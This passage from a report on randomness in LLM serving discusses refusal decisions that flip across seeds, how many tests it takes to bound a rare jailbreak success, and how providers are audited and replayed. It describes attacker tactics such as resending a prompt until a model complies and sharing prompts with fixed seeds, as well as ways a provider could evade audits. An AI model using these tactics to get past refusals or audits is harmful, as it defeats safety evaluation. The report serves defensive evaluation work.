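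The newer methods keep most of the fast software. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processes each prompt on its own, then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Detent instead finds the few settings that normally depend on the batch and fixes their values before the service starts. Its speed depends on tuning those settings for the expected traffic. When they were tuned for different traffic, one workload took more than four times as long.

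In Gond and colleagues' method, the server generates text normally, recalculates it in groups of fixed size, and discards any tokens that differ. The server does this extra computation only for requests that need reproducible answers.

### Refusals that flip

Larsen measured how much safety decisions vary in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request under 20 sampling configurations, and another model labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. The table shows how often a model's answers to the same request received different labels.

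| Model | Five seeds at T = 0 | Five seeds at T = 1 | All 20 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The changes at temperature 0 have at least two causes. One is rounding. Qwen 2.5 gave identical text with all five seeds on only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. Another is the judge, which ran at its own default temperature. It gave different labels on nine of the 154 requests where Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical.

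Many of the flips are also less alarming than they appear from the totals. If partial answers count as refusals, the average share of requests with a flip falls from 24.9% to 11.4%. Decisions were unstable on 89% of requests about copyrighted material but on 22% of those about hacking. Decisions seem to be least stable where it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

Larsen also calculated how reliable a single test is. For Llama 3.1 8B, one answer matched the most common label among all 20 answers in 92.5% of cases. When the temperature was held fixed and the comparison was with the most common label among five answers, the match rate was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen recommends testing each request at least three times, and more at higher temperatures.

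That advice suits someone who wants to know what a model usually does. By this standard, a request that the model refuses 19 times and answers once counts as a refusal, although an attacker could resend it until the model answers. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, three tests would produce no harmful answer 97% of the time.

### How many tests rule out a rare failure

Suppose a tester sends a request n times and never gets a harmful answer. The largest success probability p that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

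p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. The last column shows what an attacker could achieve if p were at this limit.

| Tests without a harmful answer | Upper limit for p | Attacker's chance within 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | practically 100% |
| 100 | 3% | practically 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |

Ruling out a success rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a success, and even then an attacker with 1,000 tries could still be likely to succeed. To show that an attacker has at most a 10% chance of success, a tester needs roughly 28 times as many tries as the attacker.

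Testing each of Larsen's 876 requests 3,000 times would take 2.6 million answers. At the 2.2 cents per attempt calculated earlier from the prices of Claude Fable 5.2, they would cost about $58,000. If the operator rotates ten system prompts and three model variants, testing all 30 combinations separately would take 79 million answers and cost $1.7 million, not counting the judge.

The tester could instead spread 3,000 tries over all 30 combinations. That bounds the average success rate at 0.1%, which is all the tester needs if an attacker gets a new combination with each request. But each combination gets only about 100 tries, so one could still have a success rate of 3%. If the service keeps one combination per account, an attacker assigned that combination would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 100 tries.

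The 95% confidence also applies to each request separately. If all 876 requests had a true harmful-answer rate of 0.1%, about 44 of them would produce no harmful answers in 3,000 tests. Being 95% confident about all of them at once takes about 9,800 tests per request.

On a fully frozen system with batch-invariant software, evaluators need to test each exact request only once, which is the advantage Lucas and colleagues had in mind. But the result may not hold when the request is reworded. A tester who wants to know how often rewordings succeed still has to try thousands of them, and can vary both the wording and the random draw in the same tests. Randomness therefore adds the most work when a tester wants a firm answer about particular requests or about each configuration separately.

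### Incidents, updates and unequal treatment

An operator who hears of a harmful answer will usually try to reproduce it. If the prompt produces that answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the operator may wrongly conclude that the report was false or that the problem has gone away.

Randomness also makes it harder to compare versions of a model after an update. A tester needs about 18,500 tries per version to detect that an update has doubled the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 0.2%, assuming the same statistical error rates used earlier for attackers who compare prompts. Randomness slows the operator's comparisons just as it slows the attacker's, although the operator can test without paying list prices or risking a ban.

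Randomness also makes ordinary software tests less reliable, because many check for an exact result. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* describes a test for vLLM, another serving program, that compares two ways of generating the same answer at temperature 0. The two should always agree, but the test sometimes failed even with batch invariance turned on. Thinking Machines Lab warns that engineers are tempted to respond to such failures by loosening the test, which may then miss a real fault.

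Randomness also makes published results harder to compare. Zhao and colleagues cite gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores in repeated runs of hosted models that were supposed to be deterministic. Two groups that attack a service with rotating system prompts may be testing different configurations without knowing it. They can still compare success rates if both use enough tries and the operator hasn't changed the pool of prompts between their tests.

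Users may also see the variation as unfair. In Larsen's study, one request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. At those rates, two people who send it have about a 60% chance of being treated differently. A person who is refused can try again if the system makes a new random draw for each request, but if it draws once per account, some users would get stricter treatment for as long as that draw applies, with no way of knowing why.

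### Checking which model a provider runs

Customers want to know whether a provider runs the model they pay for or a cheaper substitute. Faults can also go unnoticed. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an error at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues check a provider by repeating its random choices. Many serving programs choose the token with the highest value of

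zᵢ + T × gᵢ

where gᵢ is a random number calculated from the seed. This gives each token the same probability as the softmax formula, which uses the same zᵢ and T. A checker who has the model and the seed can calculate these values and see how far the provider's token was from the best one. With an honest provider, over 98% of tokens match exactly, and the rest are usually close. The method almost always recognized a model compressed to 4-bit numbers within 300 tokens.

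Without the seed, a checker can only test whether the answers look statistically right. Detecting some kinds of substitution this way takes five to ten times as much text, and a cheating provider can defeat a simple version of the test by adjusting the temperature. The seed-based method also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT.

Deliberate configuration changes can also make audits unreliable. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested audits that compare a coding service's behavior with one reference configuration. Honest providers often looked like cheats when they had changed the system prompt, sampling settings or reasoning mode. In the paper's own measurements of services that really ran Qwen3.5-27B, 68.6% of audits produced false accusations when they allowed only the default configuration, compared with 1.4% when they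 allowed nine legitimate ones.

The proposed remedy is to include the list of permitted configurations in the provider's claim. This fits poorly with a moving-target defense. The auditor must collect sample behavior from every configuration, which could require the operator to reveal its pool of system prompts. The method also assumes that the provider keeps one configuration throughout the audit, so it does not cover a service that draws a new one for each request.

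A provider could use cryptography to prove what it ran without revealing secrets. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes that the provider publish a commitment, a kind of sealed record, to its weights, hidden prompts, sampling rule and sampling key. The provider would then attach to each answer a proof that the computation matches the commitment. In principle, an operator could commit to a pool of system prompts and the rule for choosing among them.

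Generating a proof still takes a lot of computation. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of GPU time, though checking a proof of that size takes about 10 milliseconds. The proof also relies on spot checks, so at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses protected hardware instead. The provider records intermediate results for each request, and the client recalculates selected ones inside a protected area of a chip, which keeps the model secret.

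### Recording the random choices

An operator can make its random choices unpredictable to outsiders and still be able to repeat them. For each request, the log would have to contain:

- the complete prompt, including the system prompt, any delimiters and any noise the operator added
- the exact versions of the model and its filters
- the decoding settings
- the seed, or the request number and key version from which the server can recalculate it
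- the version and settings of the serving software, and the type and number of chips.

If the operator only wants to know what the user saw, it can store the answer. A replay lets it change one thing and keep the rest fixed, for example to see whether a new filter would have stopped that answer. But if a new system prompt turns the answer into a refusal, that is weak evidence of a fix, because any small change can produce a different answer. The operator still has to test the new prompt with many seeds.

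If each request gets a fresh seed from a secure generator, a leaked log doesn't help an attacker predict the next seed. If the server computes seeds from the text of requests and a secret key, the log must leave out the key.

Some serving software lets users choose the seed. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* shows a request at temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, which should give the same answer every time. On a public service, this would let outsiders reproduce each other's results, but it would also let attackers share a working prompt with its seed, so that the prompt works almost every time. Operators who want unpredictable sampling as a protection have to choose the seeds themselves.

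Recording a seed helps only if the server's calculations are reproducible too. The random numbers must be tied to the request rather than to its place in the batch, as in Zhao and colleagues' system. Other users' settings can also change the answer. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode gave different answers for the same seed whenever another request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p sampling. A defense like FlexLLM, which draws new decoding settings for each request, would constantly produce such mixed batches. Detent replayed all 512 seeded answers exactly on each of three models, with 8% to 16% lower throughput than normal serving, but it allowed only one kind of sampling.

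Gond and colleagues propose making only selected requests reproducible, which works well for planned tests and audits. It is less useful for incidents, because nobody knows in advance which ordinary request will cause one. In a comparison by Xin and colleagues, Gond and colleagues' method took four to five times as long as Detent when every request had to be reproducible.

Even then, exact replay works only on the same setup. Xin and colleagues guarantee identical answers only for one deployment, model and group of settings, and Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, software version or number format. To replay an incident a year later, the operator would have to keep the old model, the old software and the same type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* aims to remove the need for the same type of chip by using only arithmetic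 that gives the same result on all of them. An operator who can't replay exactly could still use Karvonen and colleagues' method to check whether a stored answer fits the recorded seed.

Outsiders can't repeat a result on a closed model, since they have neither the weights nor the seeds. The operator could give an auditor access to both, but a replay shows only what the recorded model would have answered. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) similarly notes that a cryptographic proof of a standardized rerun is not evidence that the original run took place. The operator would have to commit to its records when it answers the original request. Other researchers can at best re-estimate success rates, and only while the operator still offers the same model with the same pool of configurations.
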